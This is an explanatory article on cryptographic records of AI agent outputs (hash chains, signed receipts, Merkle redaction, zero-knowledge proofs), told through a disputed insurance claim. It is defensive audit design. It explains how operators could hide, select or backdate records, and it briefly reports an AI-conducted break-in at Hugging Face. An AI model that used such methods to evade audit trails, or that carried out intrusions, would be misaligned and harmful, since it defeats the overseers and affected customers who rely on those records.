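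Farley lists several outside sources for the key, including the verifier's own configuration and a web address whose link to the issuer the verifier can authenticate, for instance through the site's security certificate. The insurer's website would qualify as such an address, but the insurer controls the site and could publish a key today that it created yesterday. In a dispute about a payment from March, the customer's lawyer needs evidence of which key the recorder had in March, such as a dated copy kept by somebody else.

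Guan advises issuers to keep old public keys available for as long as records signed with them remain in use, which for an insurer may mean decades. Chueayen acknowledges that someone who steals a key years later could sign backdated records, and that nothing in the format would distinguish them from genuine ones.

### Hashes that reveal the output

The record may go to people who should not see the output, such as the staff of an outside log. A staff member who knew everything in the output except an amount up to 10,000.00 could find the amount by trying about a million hashes.

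A salt prevents this. It is a random number that the recorder hashes with the output and keeps secret from everyone who should not learn the output. With a 16-byte salt, the person at the log would have to try 2<sup>128</sup> salts for each amount, which no computer can do. The insurer gives the salt and the output to the customer's lawyer, who can then compute the hash. The insurer cannot cheat by later finding a different salt that makes 2500 produce the same hash, because that would require breaking the hash function.

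A nonce is no substitute for a salt. Guan recommends nonces that are hard to guess where the privacy of requests matters, but the sample AEX records show the nonce next to the hash, so an observer who has the record can include the nonce in every guess. The nonce does prevent observers from recognising two identical requests by their commitments. AEX's formula for an ordinary response contains neither a nonce nor a salt, so how well an output is hidden depends on how hard it is to guess the least predictable field in the response.

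Farley's format has an optional mode that gives each field its own salt, of at least 16 bytes and preferably 32. It arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree, a structure that combines them in pairs until one hash, the root, covers them all:

```
leaf = SHA-256(0x00 ‖ JCS({name, salt, value}))
node = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)
```

Suppose the insurer commits to four fields, which the format sorts by name as amount, claim, customer and reason. The recorder hashes each field into a leaf, joins the amount and claim leaves into one node and the customer and reason leaves into another, then joins the two nodes into the root and signs it. To disclose only the amount, the insurer gives the lawyer the amount, its salt, the claim leaf, the node above customer and reason, the field's position and the number of fields. The lawyer rebuilds the amount leaf, joins it with the claim leaf, joins the result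 with the other node and checks that this matches the signed root. The remaining fields stay hidden. If all four fields shared one salt, disclosing the amount would also let the lawyer test guesses at the claim number against the claim leaf.

Salting adds a risk, because if the insurer loses the salt, nobody can show which output the hash covers. An insurer with something to hide could also claim to have lost it. Giving the customer the salt with the decision avoids this. Chueayen suggests another protection, a hash that depends on a secret key, but admits that outsiders then cannot reproduce it, so the lawyer would face the same difficulty as with an HMAC.

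Implementers can also undo the protection by accident. Farley's receipts may include a plain hash of a tool's input or output, along with its length and optionally its first 256 characters. The claims agent's output is 35 characters long, so this preview would reveal all of it. Farley elsewhere prohibits tool arguments in receipts, so the sensible reading is that implementers should omit the preview for anything confidential.

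### Streamed outputs

Language models often send an answer in chunks as they generate it. A recorder that held back every chunk until the answer was complete would delay the recipient, so AEX hashes each chunk as it passes and links the hashes in a chain:

```
H_i         = SHA-256("AEX-CHUNK-V1" ‖ i ‖ JCS(C_i))
chain_0     = SHA-256("AEX-STREAM-V1" ‖ r ‖ e)
chain_i     = SHA-256(chain_(i-1) ‖ H_i)
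output_commit = chain_n
```

C_i is the i-th chunk, a small JSON object, and the formula writes i as an eight-byte number that starts at 1. The chain begins with r, the commitment to the request, and e, the commitment to the request as the service executed it. If there is no separate commitment to the executed request, e equals r. Each later value depends on the previous value and the new chunk, so the last value, chain_n, depends on every chunk and its position. The issuer signs chain_n and attaches the signed record to the final JSON chunk.

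Suppose the agent streams "approve, 4800.00", then " if the police report", then " confirms the theft". If an attacker deletes the second chunk, the verifier numbers the third chunk as 2 and calculates a two-step chain whose final value doesn't match the signed one. Swapping two chunks changes both of their hashes, which also causes a mismatch. If the attacker cuts the stream after the first chunk, the verifier calculates a correct chain_1 but never receives the signed record due at the end. If the attacker moves that record to just after the first chunk, verification still fails because the record contains chain_3, not chain_1.

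Changes that don't affect the text also break the chain. If a proxy merges two chunks into one, the words stay the same but the final value changes. AEX treats this regrouping as a change to the output, so a trusted intermediary would have to declare it in a signed receipt.

In an unmodified stream, the issuer can also sign checkpoints, each covering all the chunks so far. If the connection fails, the recipient still knows that the part before the last checkpoint is genuine, but that part can be misleading on its own. A checkpoint after the first chunk would cover "approve, 4800.00" but not its condition, so a payment system should wait for the final record before it pays.

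Guan recommends that verifiers report one of eight outcomes rather than a plain yes or no:

| Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `verified_complete` | All checks have succeeded for the whole output |
| `verified_prefix` | A checkpoint is valid and the final record has not arrived yet |
| `truncated_after_verified_prefix` | A checkpoint is valid, but the final record is missing or unusable |
| `truncated_without_terminal` | The stream ended without a valid final record |
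| `unattested_or_out_of_scope` | There is no AEX record that applies to the response |
| `request_mismatch` | The record belongs to a different request |
| `key_unavailable` | The verifier could not obtain the right key |
| `tampered` | The signature fails, the output does not match, or the record breaks another rule |

The deleted chunk, the swapped chunk and the proxy's harmless merger would all count as "tampered", so that result is not evidence of bad intent. If an attacker strips the AEX field from an ordinary response, the result is "unattested", the same as for a provider that never signs anything. A client that expects a signed response should therefore treat a missing signature as a failure.

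Verification adds little work. Guan ran five scenarios 20 times each on a prototype. The gateway's median verification time was 0.495 milliseconds for a simple response, 0.843 milliseconds for a stream with checkpoints, and 1.491 milliseconds for the slowest scenario, a stream with a receipt for a declared change. Everything ran on one computer, including the fetching of public keys, and a simulator replaced the language model. Over a real network, fetching a key could easily take longer than all the cryptography, though a verifier can keep keys it has already fetched. The figures are good evidence that hashing and signature checks take little time, but they do not predict the delay in a working claims system.

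### Two current drafts

Farley's and Chueayen's proposals are both Internet-Drafts, which are not standards but working documents that individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops many of the internet's technical standards. A draft lapses after at most six months unless a new version replaces it, and according to the notice printed on every draft, it is inappropriate to cite one except as work in progress. The latest versions are revision 03 of Farley's draft (29 August 2026) and revision 02 of Chueayen's (8 August 2026). Even JCS, which has not changed since 2020, is an informational document outside the IETF's standards track.

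| | Farley, revision 03 | Chueayen, revision 02 |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Whether a policy let an agent use a tool | Whether a request could go to the model provider |
| Request hash | Optional, as a hash of the tool's input | Required |
| Output hash | Optional, as a hash of the tool's output | None |
| Protection against replay | Time, plus a nonce if the implementer adds one | Time and a unique record number |
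| Type and version | Type required, no version number | Version number required |
| Key | Identifier only | Full public key, which must match a trusted copy |
| Writing the record as bytes | JCS | Similar to JCS, with its own rule for numbers |
| Salted fields | Optional | None |
| Link to the previous record | Optional | Optional |
| Signature algorithms | Ed25519, ES256 or ML-DSA-65 | Ed25519 |

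ML-DSA-65 is the only one of these signature algorithms that protects against a large quantum computer, which gives Farley's format an advantage for long-lived records. The two ways of writing numbers agree on 4800 but not on very small values. JCS writes 0.00005 in full, while Chueayen's issuers must round it before signing. Software that checks one format therefore may not be able to check the other.

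Neither draft is mainly about an agent's output. In Chueayen's receipts, the outcome "ALLOWED" means that the insurer's software let the request go to the language model. It does not mean that the agent approved the claim. In Farley's, "allow" means that the agent had permission to use a tool, such as a payment tool, and Farley warns that this is not evidence that the tool ran.

Farley's draft has also changed in ways that affect whether old records pass verification. Revision 01, from April, gave contradictory instructions about whether to sign the data or a hash of it. Revision 02 corrected that, but a reviewer who built an independent verifier then found contradictions about which part of the record the signature covers. The current text describes two layouts, both in use, that require different signing rules. An insurer that adopts the format should store the exact revision with its records,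 because a verifier who applies the wrong rule will reject a genuine signature.

Farley's format allows new record types, so the insurer could define one with a required output hash to record "approve, 4800.00" itself. Chueayen's verifiers must reject any record with a top-level field that the draft does not list, so adding an output hash would require a new version of the draft.

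## What comparison with a later version shows

Suppose the customer's lawyer has a validly signed record of the agent's output. The lawyer hashes the text that reached the payment system, "approve, 2500", and compares that hash with the one in the record. Whether or not the hashes match, the lawyer could easily read too much into the result.

### A match and a mismatch

If the hashes match, the delivered data equal the recorded data. If the hashes were computed over a canonical form, the two are equal as data objects, though their bytes may differ. A match does not rule out changes that were reversed before delivery. If the cap had cut the amount to 2500 and the reviewer had restored it to 4800.00, the final text would match the record and contain no trace of either change.

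A match also covers only the data that was hashed. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that C2PA, an industry standard for attaching signed histories to images and other media, ignores any bits inside an "exclusion range" when it checks a file, so somebody can alter those bits without causing a mismatch. The insurer could have a similar gap. If the recorder hashes the agent's closing message but not the arguments of the payment call, the message can match even when the money goes to a different account.

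If the hashes do not match, the delivered data differ from the recorded data. The mismatch does not show who changed them, at which stage, by how much, or with what permission. It does not even show that anyone changed the output, because the lawyer may have used the wrong claim's record or copied the text with an extra line break at the end.

Comparing a single proof with the current data can show only that the data changed somewhere between the recorder and the auditor. ArkForge claims more in its March post, which presents this comparison as a way for an auditor to find where the change occurred.

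### Why somebody has to keep the original text

If the insurer has kept only the hash, the lawyer can establish that the agent did not output "approve, 2500", but not what it did output. If the recorder used no salt, or the lawyer has the salt, the lawyer can guess the output and check the guess by hashing it. The customer suspects 4800.00, and hashing "approve, 4800.00" would confirm her suspicion. Guessing works for a sixteen-character decision but is hopeless for a page of reasoning about the damage, because one wrong comma changes the hash.

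Keeping the original is awkward because it often contains the personal data that the middleware was meant to remove. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a compromise in which the log holds hashes and basic metadata, and the full data are encrypted and stored elsewhere. The recorder derives a separate key for each event from a master key for the period. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys, decrypts those three texts, hashes them and checks the results against the log. Anyone who obtains the master key, for instance by subpoena, can decrypt everything from that period.

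Other designs keep hashes in place of the original content. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do, erases the encrypted contents after a retention period but keeps their hashes, so the log still passes its checks. The operator can then prove that a decision took place and what its outcome was, but can no longer recover the content. *Mandato* (2026) replaces sensitive values in its log with hashes so that an operator can disclose a value later without storing personal data in bulk, though somebody must still have the value to disclose it. If an insurer deletes its originals after one year but customers have three years to sue, then for the remaining two years it can show that a text is false but cannot produce the true one.

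### Locating the change

The agent's output passes through three middleware stages, the formatter, the cap and the human review, before it reaches the payment system. Comparing a single record made at the agent boundary with the delivered text shows that the change happened somewhere in those three stages. If the original text was kept, the lawyer can also see that 4800.00 became 2500, but not which stage changed it, because either the cap or the reviewer could have made that cut.

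Suppose the insurer also makes a record after each stage. The letters stand for hashes.

| Recording point | Text at that point | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| After the agent | approve, 4800.00 | A |
| After the formatter | approve, 4800 | B |
| After the cap | approve, 2500 | C |
| After the review | approve, 2500 | C |

The lawyer compares each hash with the next. A differs from B, so the formatter changed the text, and B differs from C, so the cap changed it too. The last two hashes are equal, so the text left the review unchanged. The hashes alone don't show which change was more serious. The lawyer needs the stored texts to see that the formatter dropped two zeros while the cap removed 2300.

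The records show only that a change happened between two recording points, a stretch that includes the connections as well as the stage. If a faulty message queue altered the text after the formatter's record and before the cap received it, the cap would appear to have made the change. To distinguish these cases, the formatter would have to sign what it sends and the cap would have to sign what it receives. All the records also need the same request hash, or somebody could assemble a plausible sequence from different claims. The inference assumes that each signer recorded the text it actually handled.

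### Which version the reviewer approved

ArkForge's post again suggests comparing a text's hash with the proof's, this time to check whether the text is the version a reviewer approved. In the claims case, this gives the wrong result. The proof covers "approve, 4800.00", which the agent produced before the cap ran, but the reviewer approved "approve, 2500", so the hashes differ even though the reviewer did nothing wrong.

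To establish what the reviewer approved, the insurer needs a separate signed statement about the review. It could look like this:

```
{
  "type": "review-decision/v1",
  "request_hash": "(64 characters)",
  "agent_output_hash": "A",
  "shown_hash": "C",
  "decision": "approve",
  "released_hash": "C",
  "reviewed_at": "2026-03-03T11:02:10Z",
  "key_id": "reviewer-18"
}
```

"shown_hash" is the hash of what the review screen displayed, and "released_hash" is the hash of what left the review. They differ if the reviewer edited the output. If what the payment system received does not match "released_hash", it changed after the approval.

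The reviewer should sign with a key that nobody else can use. If the insurer's server signs for everyone, the statement shows only that the server recorded an approval, so the reviewer can plausibly deny having given it. Signatures by individual reviewers are not yet a standard feature. *AuditWeave* (2026), a software library that keeps evidence about AI-assisted data processing, lists them among its planned extensions.

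The content of the screen matters as much as the signed data. If the screen displayed only "approve, 2500", the signature shows consent to a payment of 2500, but not to a cut from 4800.00, which the reviewer may not have known about. Adding the agent's hash to the statement doesn't solve this, because nobody can read an amount from a hash. The screen has to display both versions, and "shown_hash" has to cover both. If the data include an account number that the screen leaves out, a hash of the data would make it appear that the reviewer approved a number they never saw.

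### Transform receipts

Records at several points show that the text changed between them, but they don't include an acknowledgement from any component that it made the change. A transform receipt adds one, in the form of a signed statement by a named component that it turned the output with one hash into the output with another.

AEX has two kinds of statement for this purpose. In an origin-output receipt, the source of the output signs the hash of the complete original, together with the hash of the request. In an output-transform receipt, a component signs the hash of what it received, the hash of what it passed on, the request hash and a label for the rule it applied. The last component puts all these receipts into the final record, which it signs and sends with the output. For the disputed claim, with the text in a string field of a JSON object, the chain would look like this:

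```
origin output      agent runtime                          A
output transform   formatter      "number-format/v1"      A → B
output transform   cap            "policy-limit/v3"       B → C
final record       gateway                                C
```

The chain of transforms must start at the hash in the origin receipt, and each transform must start at the hash where the previous one ended. The last must end at the hash in the final record, and that hash must match the delivered output. The verifier checks every signature and decides separately whether to trust each signer. If the insurer left out the cap's receipt, the chain would stop at B while the final record contained C, and verification would fail.

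Each receipt also labels the output as a single object or a stream, because AEX computes the two hashes by different formulas. In Guan's sample record, a provider streamed its answer and a gateway collected the chunks into one object, a change recorded as "buffer-and-collapse/v1". The hashes before and after differ even if the words are identical, so a verifier who ignored the labels could compare hashes computed by different formulas. The labels must therefore match from link to link, just as the hashes must.

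A verifier can check this chain without seeing the original or any intermediate text. This helps protect privacy, but the customer would learn only that the output changed twice, which components changed it and under which labels, not that A stood for 4800.00. Guan treats such details about the changes as a possible leak, since they reveal that a rewrite took place. They are useful to a customer like her because she can then ask for the original.

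The insurer also decides how finely to divide the chain. A gateway that ran both the formatter and the cap could sign a single receipt from A to C with the label "post-processing/v1". The chain would still close, but the receipt would give much less information about what happened between A and C.

#### Why rewritten streams have no checkpoints

Guan forbids checkpoints once a component has rewritten the output. A checkpoint is a signed statement that the source's own stream began with certain chunks. If the agent streamed "approve, 4800.00" and signed a checkpoint, and the cap then changed the amount, the customer would receive "approve, 2500" with a valid signature for the beginning of a different text. Software that checked only whether the checkpoint was valid might report the first part of the answer as genuine.

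AEX could in principle let each component sign a link from the beginning of one stream to the beginning of the next. Guan leaves this out of the first version because it would make the protocol and the verifier much more complex. The recipient of a rewritten stream therefore can't rely on any of it until the final record arrives, and a verifier must report "tampered" if it finds both checkpoints and transform receipts in one stream.

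The receipts take little time to check. In Guan's tests, one transform receipt added about 0.2 milliseconds to the median verification time for an ordinary response. A stream with a receipt took about 0.65 milliseconds longer to verify than an unmodified stream with checkpoints. Measured at the client, the ordinary response with the receipt was slightly faster than the one without (2.225 versus 2.287 milliseconds), so the time the receipt adds is smaller than the noise. A real chain would also need a public key for every signer.

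#### What the label on a receipt is worth

According to Guan, AEX does not prove that an accepted change was correct, reasonable or minimal. The cap's receipt contains two hashes and the label "policy-limit/v3", but the signature check does not verify that the label describes what happened to the amount. If a bug had turned 4800 into 25, the receipt would have the same label, a different final hash and an equally valid signature. A tool meant to redact a name could also remove the sentence "the customer may appeal", and its receipt would still have the label "redact-names/v2".

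The receipt is still useful because it narrows a dispute about the whole system to one component, one pair of texts and one named rule. The component's owner can no longer claim that the change happened elsewhere, but the verifier needs further evidence to find out whether the component followed its rule.

### Running the change again

The simplest way for the verifier to get further evidence is to run the cap on the text whose hash is B and check whether the result hashes to C. If it does, the cap accounts for the whole difference between the two texts.

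This needs a deterministic transformation, one that always gives the same output for the same input, and the exact program and settings used that day. The cap may look up the limit in a table that the insurer has since updated, and running it against today's table could give 3000. A useful transform receipt would therefore also contain hashes of the program and of every setting and table it used. AEX's sample receipts lack these hashes. The insurer would also have to keep the files themselves. *NovaFabric* (2026) signs a capsule of a complete agent session and adds an outside timestamp. An insurer could extend that approach to its middleware and keep the inputs, program versions and settings together under one signature.

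The formatter and the cap are easy to run again. A filter that uses a second language model to judge whether an answer is safe is harder to repeat, because the model may give a different result the next time or may no longer be available. Nobody can repeat a human review exactly, so the signed review statement has to suffice for that step.

A successful re-run shows that the cap limits payments to 2500 and did so here, but not whether the cap was permitted. The lawyer has to check whether the customer's policy contains that limit.

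### Checking a redacted copy

Re-running requires the verifier to have the original, which is a problem if the change was meant to hide part of it. If the change only removes whole fields, the salted Merkle tree from Farley's format lets the recipient check the remaining fields without the original. When the middleware removes the customer's name, it leaves that field's hash in place, so the recipient can still rebuild the root and compare it with the signed one. If the two match, the remaining fields are exactly as the recorder signed them, and the recipient can see that a field is missing.

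This is stronger evidence than a transform receipt, because the recipient does not have to trust the redactor about the fields that remain. C2PA handles redaction in a similar way. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Awan and Collomosse, 2026) explains that an editor can remove a statement, such as where a photo was taken, while leaving its hash in the signed part of the file.

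The recipient cannot tell whether the redactor removed the right field. In Farley's tree the hash covers a field's name as well as its value, so redaction hides both. Suppose the recipient has the amount, the claim and the reason, and the hidden field falls alphabetically between "claim" and "reason". It could be "customer", which the redactor was supposed to remove, or "condition", with the words "only if the police report confirms the theft". Fixing the list of fields in advance would prevent this confusion.

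The recorder also has to choose the pieces before anyone knows what will need hiding. If the agent's reasoning is one long field, the middleware can't mask a name in it without removing the whole field. The recorder could hash every sentence separately, but it would then have to store more salts and hashes. The tree doesn't help with the cap, which replaces a value instead of removing one.

*Trustworthy and Confidential SBOM Exchange* (2025) extends the idea to documents with several kinds of reader. An SBOM lists the components inside a piece of software, and a manufacturer may want to keep parts of that list from competitors. The paper's system, Petra, hashes the plain document as a tree, encrypts the sensitive fields under rules about who may read them, and then hashes the redacted tree. Everyone receives the same document, but each reader can decrypt only the permitted fields. An insurer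 could use such a scheme to give one file to the customer, the auditor and the repair shop.

Researchers have also built signatures that stay valid after one kind of edit. *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025) describes one for cropping images. It cannot handle scaling or blurring, but its proofs are smaller and quicker to check than those of the more general method, which uses zero-knowledge proofs.

### Proving an edit without showing the original

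A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For an edited output, the editor would prove that they know a text the recorder signed, and that a given rule turns it into the text the verifier received. The verifier learns the edited text and the rule, but not the original. Unlike a transform receipt, the proof doesn't depend on the editor's honesty, because an editor who applied a different rule could not produce it.

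Most of the measurements come from photography, where a camera signs the picture and a newspaper then crops it. Greiner, Mowery and Soni (2026), in *HyperVerITAS*, compared four systems that prove such edits. They cropped images to half their size on a laptop with 36 GB of memory. At 33 megapixels, three of the systems finished:

| System | Time to prove | Peak memory | Time to check | Size of proof |
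|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperVerITAS | 6.7 minutes | 27.4 GB | 63 seconds | 363 MB |
| TilesProof-MT | 30 minutes | 3.1 GB | 297 seconds | 129 KB |
| VIMz | 112 minutes | 9.4 GB | 0.5 seconds | 11 KB |

The fourth system, the older VerITAS, ran out of memory above about 4 megapixels. HyperVerITAS proves fastest, but its proof is more than three times the size of the uncompressed image, which is about 100 MB. Another version of HyperVerITAS produces proofs of about 55 KB but could not handle images above 8 megapixels on that laptop. A newspaper with many readers would probably prefer VIMz, since the slow proving step happens only once, while every reader has to check the proof.

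Greiner and colleagues also found that details of an edit can reveal the original. Turning a colour image grey involves rounding, and VerITAS publishes the rounding errors as part of its proof. A recipient could combine those errors with the grey image to reconstruct the colours accurately. HyperVerITAS hides the errors and proves only that they are small.

An agent's decision is tiny compared with a photograph, so these times are a poor guide to how long a proof would take in the claims case. Awan and Collomosse's figures are more relevant. Their method, soft redaction, replaces a value with a proof about it, for example that a photographer took a picture within a certain distance of a public landmark. On a laptop, a proof took 0.64 seconds to make and 222 milliseconds to check, and was 768 bytes long. The insurer could use the same approach to prove that the agent's original amount was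 above the policy limit without disclosing the amount.

The published formula has a gap, however. The prover makes a new commitment to the hidden value and proves a statement about the value in that commitment. Awan and Collomosse write that the old hash, which stays in the signed file, ties the proof to the original value, but the statement being proved does not include that hash. An insurer that followed the formula could commit to 2600 instead of 4800, truthfully prove that 2600 is above the limit, and attach the proof to the record. To close the gap, the proof would also have to show that the committed value produces the old hash. Reproducing an ordinary hash function inside such a proof takes a lot of computation. Greiner and colleagues call SHA-256 prohibitive for a 90 MB image, though a text of a few dozen characters would need far less computation.

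Repeated proofs also make small values hard to hide. Awan and Collomosse warn that someone allowed to request many proofs can narrow down a hidden location. Twenty well-chosen questions of the form "is it above 5000?" would reveal an amount up to 10,000.00, because each answer halves the remaining range.

#### Proofs about ordinary programs

Designing a proof for each kind of edit takes specialist work. A zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, avoids this by running an ordinary program and producing a proof of the run. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) gives the statement being proved as "I executed this program on this input and obtained this output." The verifier can check the proof in milliseconds even if the run took hours. *Generating Privacy-Preserving Personalized Advice with Zero-Knowledge Proofs and LLMs*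 (2025) presents this as a substitute for rerunning the program that also allows parts of the input to stay private. The insurer could compile the code that applies its cap for a zkVM and prove that the cap turned the signed original into 2500, provided the program also checked the original against the recorder's hash.

Proving a program's execution takes more computation the more instructions the program executes, as *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) explains. A cap executes very few, while a filter built on a language model executes an enormous number. To reduce the computation, developers have their compilers optimise the program before proving it. A compiler error can produce a program that behaves differently from the one they wrote, and the proof would then be valid for the wrong program. An auditor who has read the cap's source code must therefore also establish that the proven program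 was correctly compiled from it.

The parties to the claims dispute don't need all this. The customer is entitled to know what the system decided about her, so the insurer can show the original to her lawyer, who can reapply the cap. Zero-knowledge proofs make more sense when the original contains other people's data or something the insurer may lawfully keep secret, such as its fraud criteria.

### Hand-offs between organisations

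So far, one organisation has run every stage. Suppose instead that the insurer's agent asks a repair firm's agent to estimate the damage, and the repair firm's agent replies "estimate, 4650.00". If the figure is wrong, the insurer has to show that the repair firm released it, and the repair firm has to show that the insurer asked for it.

Liu and Yu designed their records for this situation. Each organisation's runtime signs the outputs it releases, as in the prototype described at the start, so the repair firm's record covers "estimate, 4650.00". The record also identifies its parent (the record of the agent that handed over the task) and gives its depth (the number of steps from the start of the chain). If somebody withholds a record from the middle of the chain, the number of records no longer matches the stated depth.

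Liu and Yu compare three ways to tie a record to its parent. In a signed linked list, the repair firm includes a hash of the insurer's record in its own record and signs the result. In a Merkle chain, the repair firm includes a root that covers all the earlier records, which could allow shorter proofs about a single ancestor. In a co-signed graph, both organisations sign the same statement, which contains the hash of the insurer's record and every field of the repair firm's record, including the hash of the estimate.

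The linked list, the Merkle chain and the co-signed graph all reveal a removed or altered record as long as the keys are safe. If a thief steals the repair firm's key, only the co-signed graph exposes a forged record. The thief can write a new record with an estimate of 9000, copy the hash of a genuine record from the insurer into it as the parent, and sign it. In the linked list, this record passes every check, because the hash comes from a record that others can read and only the repair firm's signature is required. In the Merkle chain, the thief also succeeds, by recalculating the root from the same records. The co-signed graph requires the insurer's signature on the link, which the thief can't make, so the verifier rejects the record.

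This protection works only if the insurer's signing service compares each request with the tasks its agent really handed over. A service that signed every request from a known partner would also sign the thief's, and Liu and Yu's proof assumes that organisations with safe keys sign only legitimate links. The co-signed graph also needs the insurer's service to be online, and a hand-off fails if the service refuses or doesn't answer in time. In the live test, the parent signed only after the other agent had written its answer, because the statement includes the answer's hash, so a refusal would not have prevented the work. A thief with both organisations' keys can defeat all three designs, and one with only the repair firm's key can still rewrite later steps that took place entirely within that firm.

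Liu and Yu tested the checking software with 27,000 deliberately damaged chains, and it rejected every one. They describe this as a test of whether the program follows its own rules, not as a measure of security. In the live test, one agent found another through a published description and sent it a task. The second agent called a tool and had a small language model write the answer. They ran 30 tasks for each condition:

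| Condition | Mean time per task | Size of evidence | Link forged with the stolen key |
|---|---|---|---|
| No records | 770.8 ms | None | Nothing to check |
| Linked list | 826.2 ms | 1,868 bytes | Accepted |
| Co-signed graph | 813.1 ms | 2,096 bytes | Rejected |

All 30 chains in the co-signed condition passed verification, and the mean time was 42.3 milliseconds, or 5.5%, longer than without records. This is only a rough estimate of the time the records add. The linked list does less work than the co-signed graph but took longer, so chance variation must account for part of the difference. Making and checking the co-signed records took about 28 milliseconds, compared with 681 milliseconds for the language model. The forged link was a single planned demonstration, so it does not measure how often such attacks would succeed.

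Everything in the live test ran on one computer. In a separate test, Liu and Yu placed the two signing services and a coordinator on three Amazon servers in different data-centre zones. All 1,000 co-signed chains passed. Issuing the records took 3.651 milliseconds on average, and verifying them took 5.015. The verifier also rejected a replayed record, an unregistered parent and a revoked key. These times exclude encrypted connections, a key-management service and the language model, and no independent organisations took part. An insurer and a repair firm on separate networks should expect longer delays, and they would also have to agree who maintains the list of trusted keys.

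## Missing, selected and backdated records

The customer's lawyer asks the insurer for every output record on the disputed claim and receives one. Its signature is valid, and its hash matches the text the insurer presents. The lawyer still can't tell whether the agent produced other outputs for the same claim, because a signature protects only its own record and can't show whether other records were deleted or never made.

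Records can also go missing without bad intent. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* profiles an open-source recorder for AI agents. In it, the recorder's developer, Brian Kuan, cites the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. AI carried out the attack in roughly 17,600 actions over five days, and according to Kuan, only some of the logs could be retrieved.

### Five runs and one record

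A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so an insurer that dislikes an answer can ask again. Suppose the agent has a 30% chance of offering this customer 2500 or less. The insurer runs it five times and records only a result it likes. If the runs are independent, the chances are:

```
no welcome result in five runs   = 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17
at least one welcome result      = 1 − 0.17 = 0.83
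```

Ten runs would raise the 83% to 97%. Even a result with a 5% chance in each run has a 90% chance of appearing at least once in 45 runs.

The record would pass every check, because the agent produced the text, the recorder signed the exact bytes, and the date is correct. But the lawyer will read it as the agent's decision on the claim, when the insurer picked it from five outputs. To hide the other four, the insurer only has to leave them out if it submits outputs to the recorder itself. If the recorder sits in the data path, the insurer has to route those runs around it or delete their records afterwards.

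### Recording the request before the answer exists

To make selection harder, the recorder can sign a record of each request before passing the request to the agent, when nobody knows the answer yet. This first record contains the request hash, a random identifier and the time, and the recorder immediately sends it to someone outside the insurer. When the answer arrives, the recorder signs a second record that refers to the first. If the run fails, it signs a record of the failure instead. If an insurer ran the agent five times and kept only one answer, there would be records of five requests and one answer, and the lawyer could ask about the other four. Medical journals require researchers to register clinical trials in advance for a similar reason.

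The insurer could get around this in several ways. It could say that four runs timed out, so the lawyer should ask how often runs normally time out. It could enter the extra runs under invented claim numbers or label them as tests. Or it could run a copy of the agent with no recorder attached, pick an answer, and feed that answer to the recorder as the result of a single official run. The provider's bill is a partial check, because it may include model calls missing from the insurer's records. But one run may involve a dozen calls, and the bill may not show which claim each call was for.

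The Internet-Draft *Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Gomes Marques, 2026) adds stricter rules to Farley's format for use in regulated industries. It describes two ways to make records hard to skip. The recorder can block any action it can't record, and the recipient can reject anything that arrives without a valid record. If the insurer's payment system rejected requests without valid records, every payment would have a record. The four discarded runs would still be hidden, though, because their outputs never reach the payment system.

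### Deleting record 57

An insurer could also record every run and delete the awkward records later. A hash chain is meant to expose this by including in each record the hash of the one before. According to the project's documentation, *halo-record*, its software puts the previous record's hash into the new record, writes the result in canonical form and hashes it with SHA-256. The first record has no predecessor, so it contains 64 zeros instead. In the middle of a chain, the links look like this:

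```
record 56   contains h55   and hashes to h56
record 57   contains h56   and hashes to h57
record 58   contains h57   and hashes to h58
```

Suppose the chain has 100 records, and record 57 contains the hash of "approve, 4800.00". If somebody removes record 57 and changes nothing else, the check fails because record 58 still contains h57, but the record before it is now record 56, which hashes to h56.

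To hide the deletion, the insurer replaces h57 with h56 in record 58. This changes the hash of record 58, so record 59 has to change too, and so on to the end of the chain. If the records are signed, the insurer must sign all 43 changed records again. At the speed of Liu and Yu's prototype, that would take about seven milliseconds. The new chain has 99 records, and all its links and signatures are valid.

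Only a party that stored the old chain's state (the number of records and the hash of the last one) at record 57 or later can detect the change.

| Stored state | In the new chain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 56 records, h56 | Record 56 still hashes to h56 | Deletion not detected |
| 57 records, h57 | Record 57 has another hash | Detected |
| 80 records, h80 | Record 80 has another hash | Detected |
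| 100 records, h100 | There are only 99 records | Detected |

A customer who received a copy of record 80 with her decision could detect the deletion too, because her copy contains h79, which no longer appears in the chain.

Deleting records from the end is even easier. If the insurer removes records 91 to 100, the remaining 90 still form a valid chain and nothing needs signing again. Only someone who knows the chain was longer will notice.

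### Asqav's claim and Halo-record's

Asqav is a software toolkit that signs each of an agent's actions and links the records in a hash chain. Its developer, João André Gomes Marques, who also wrote the draft on compliance receipts, claims in Help Net Security's *Asqav* (April 2026) that if someone tries to omit an entry, "the chain breaks and verification fails". The *halo-record* documentation disagrees about chains that operators hold themselves. It says such a chain can show that nobody edited or reordered the records, but the operator can delete a bad day's records and rebuild the chain, or never write a record at all.

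Asqav's claim holds when somebody removes a record from the middle of a chain and can't rebuild the rest, as with an intruder who can edit the insurer's files but doesn't have the signing key. The claim also holds when an outsider has stored a late enough state of the chain. It fails if the key holder re-signs the later records, if the missing records were at the end, or if nobody made a record in the first place.

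Halo-record's claim holds whenever one party controls both the records and everything needed to rebuild the chain. In Halo-record's format, write access to the file is enough, because anyone can compute the hashes that make up the chain. Asqav's signatures therefore protect better against intruders. They protect against the insurer only if someone else, such as a hosted signing service, holds the key.

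Asqav's timestamps can also make late deletion riskier if an outside authority issues them. The August version of the draft requires each record to have a timestamp that covers both its contents and its signature, but it lets the issuer run the timestamp authority itself. An insurer that did so could backdate new timestamps as easily as new records. With an outside authority, an insurer that rebuilt its March records in June would have to obtain new timestamps with June dates, and a verifier who compared those with the dates in the records would notice. The insurer could avoid this by keeping two versions of the chain from the beginning and having both timestamped.

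In that same version, Gomes Marques accepts Halo-record's point, acknowledging that a chain can pass every mandatory check without showing that every action produced a record, and that a chain with its end cut off is still valid. Asqav's published test cases include a chain that omits an action and still passes verification. The claim from April was therefore too broad, by its developer's later account.

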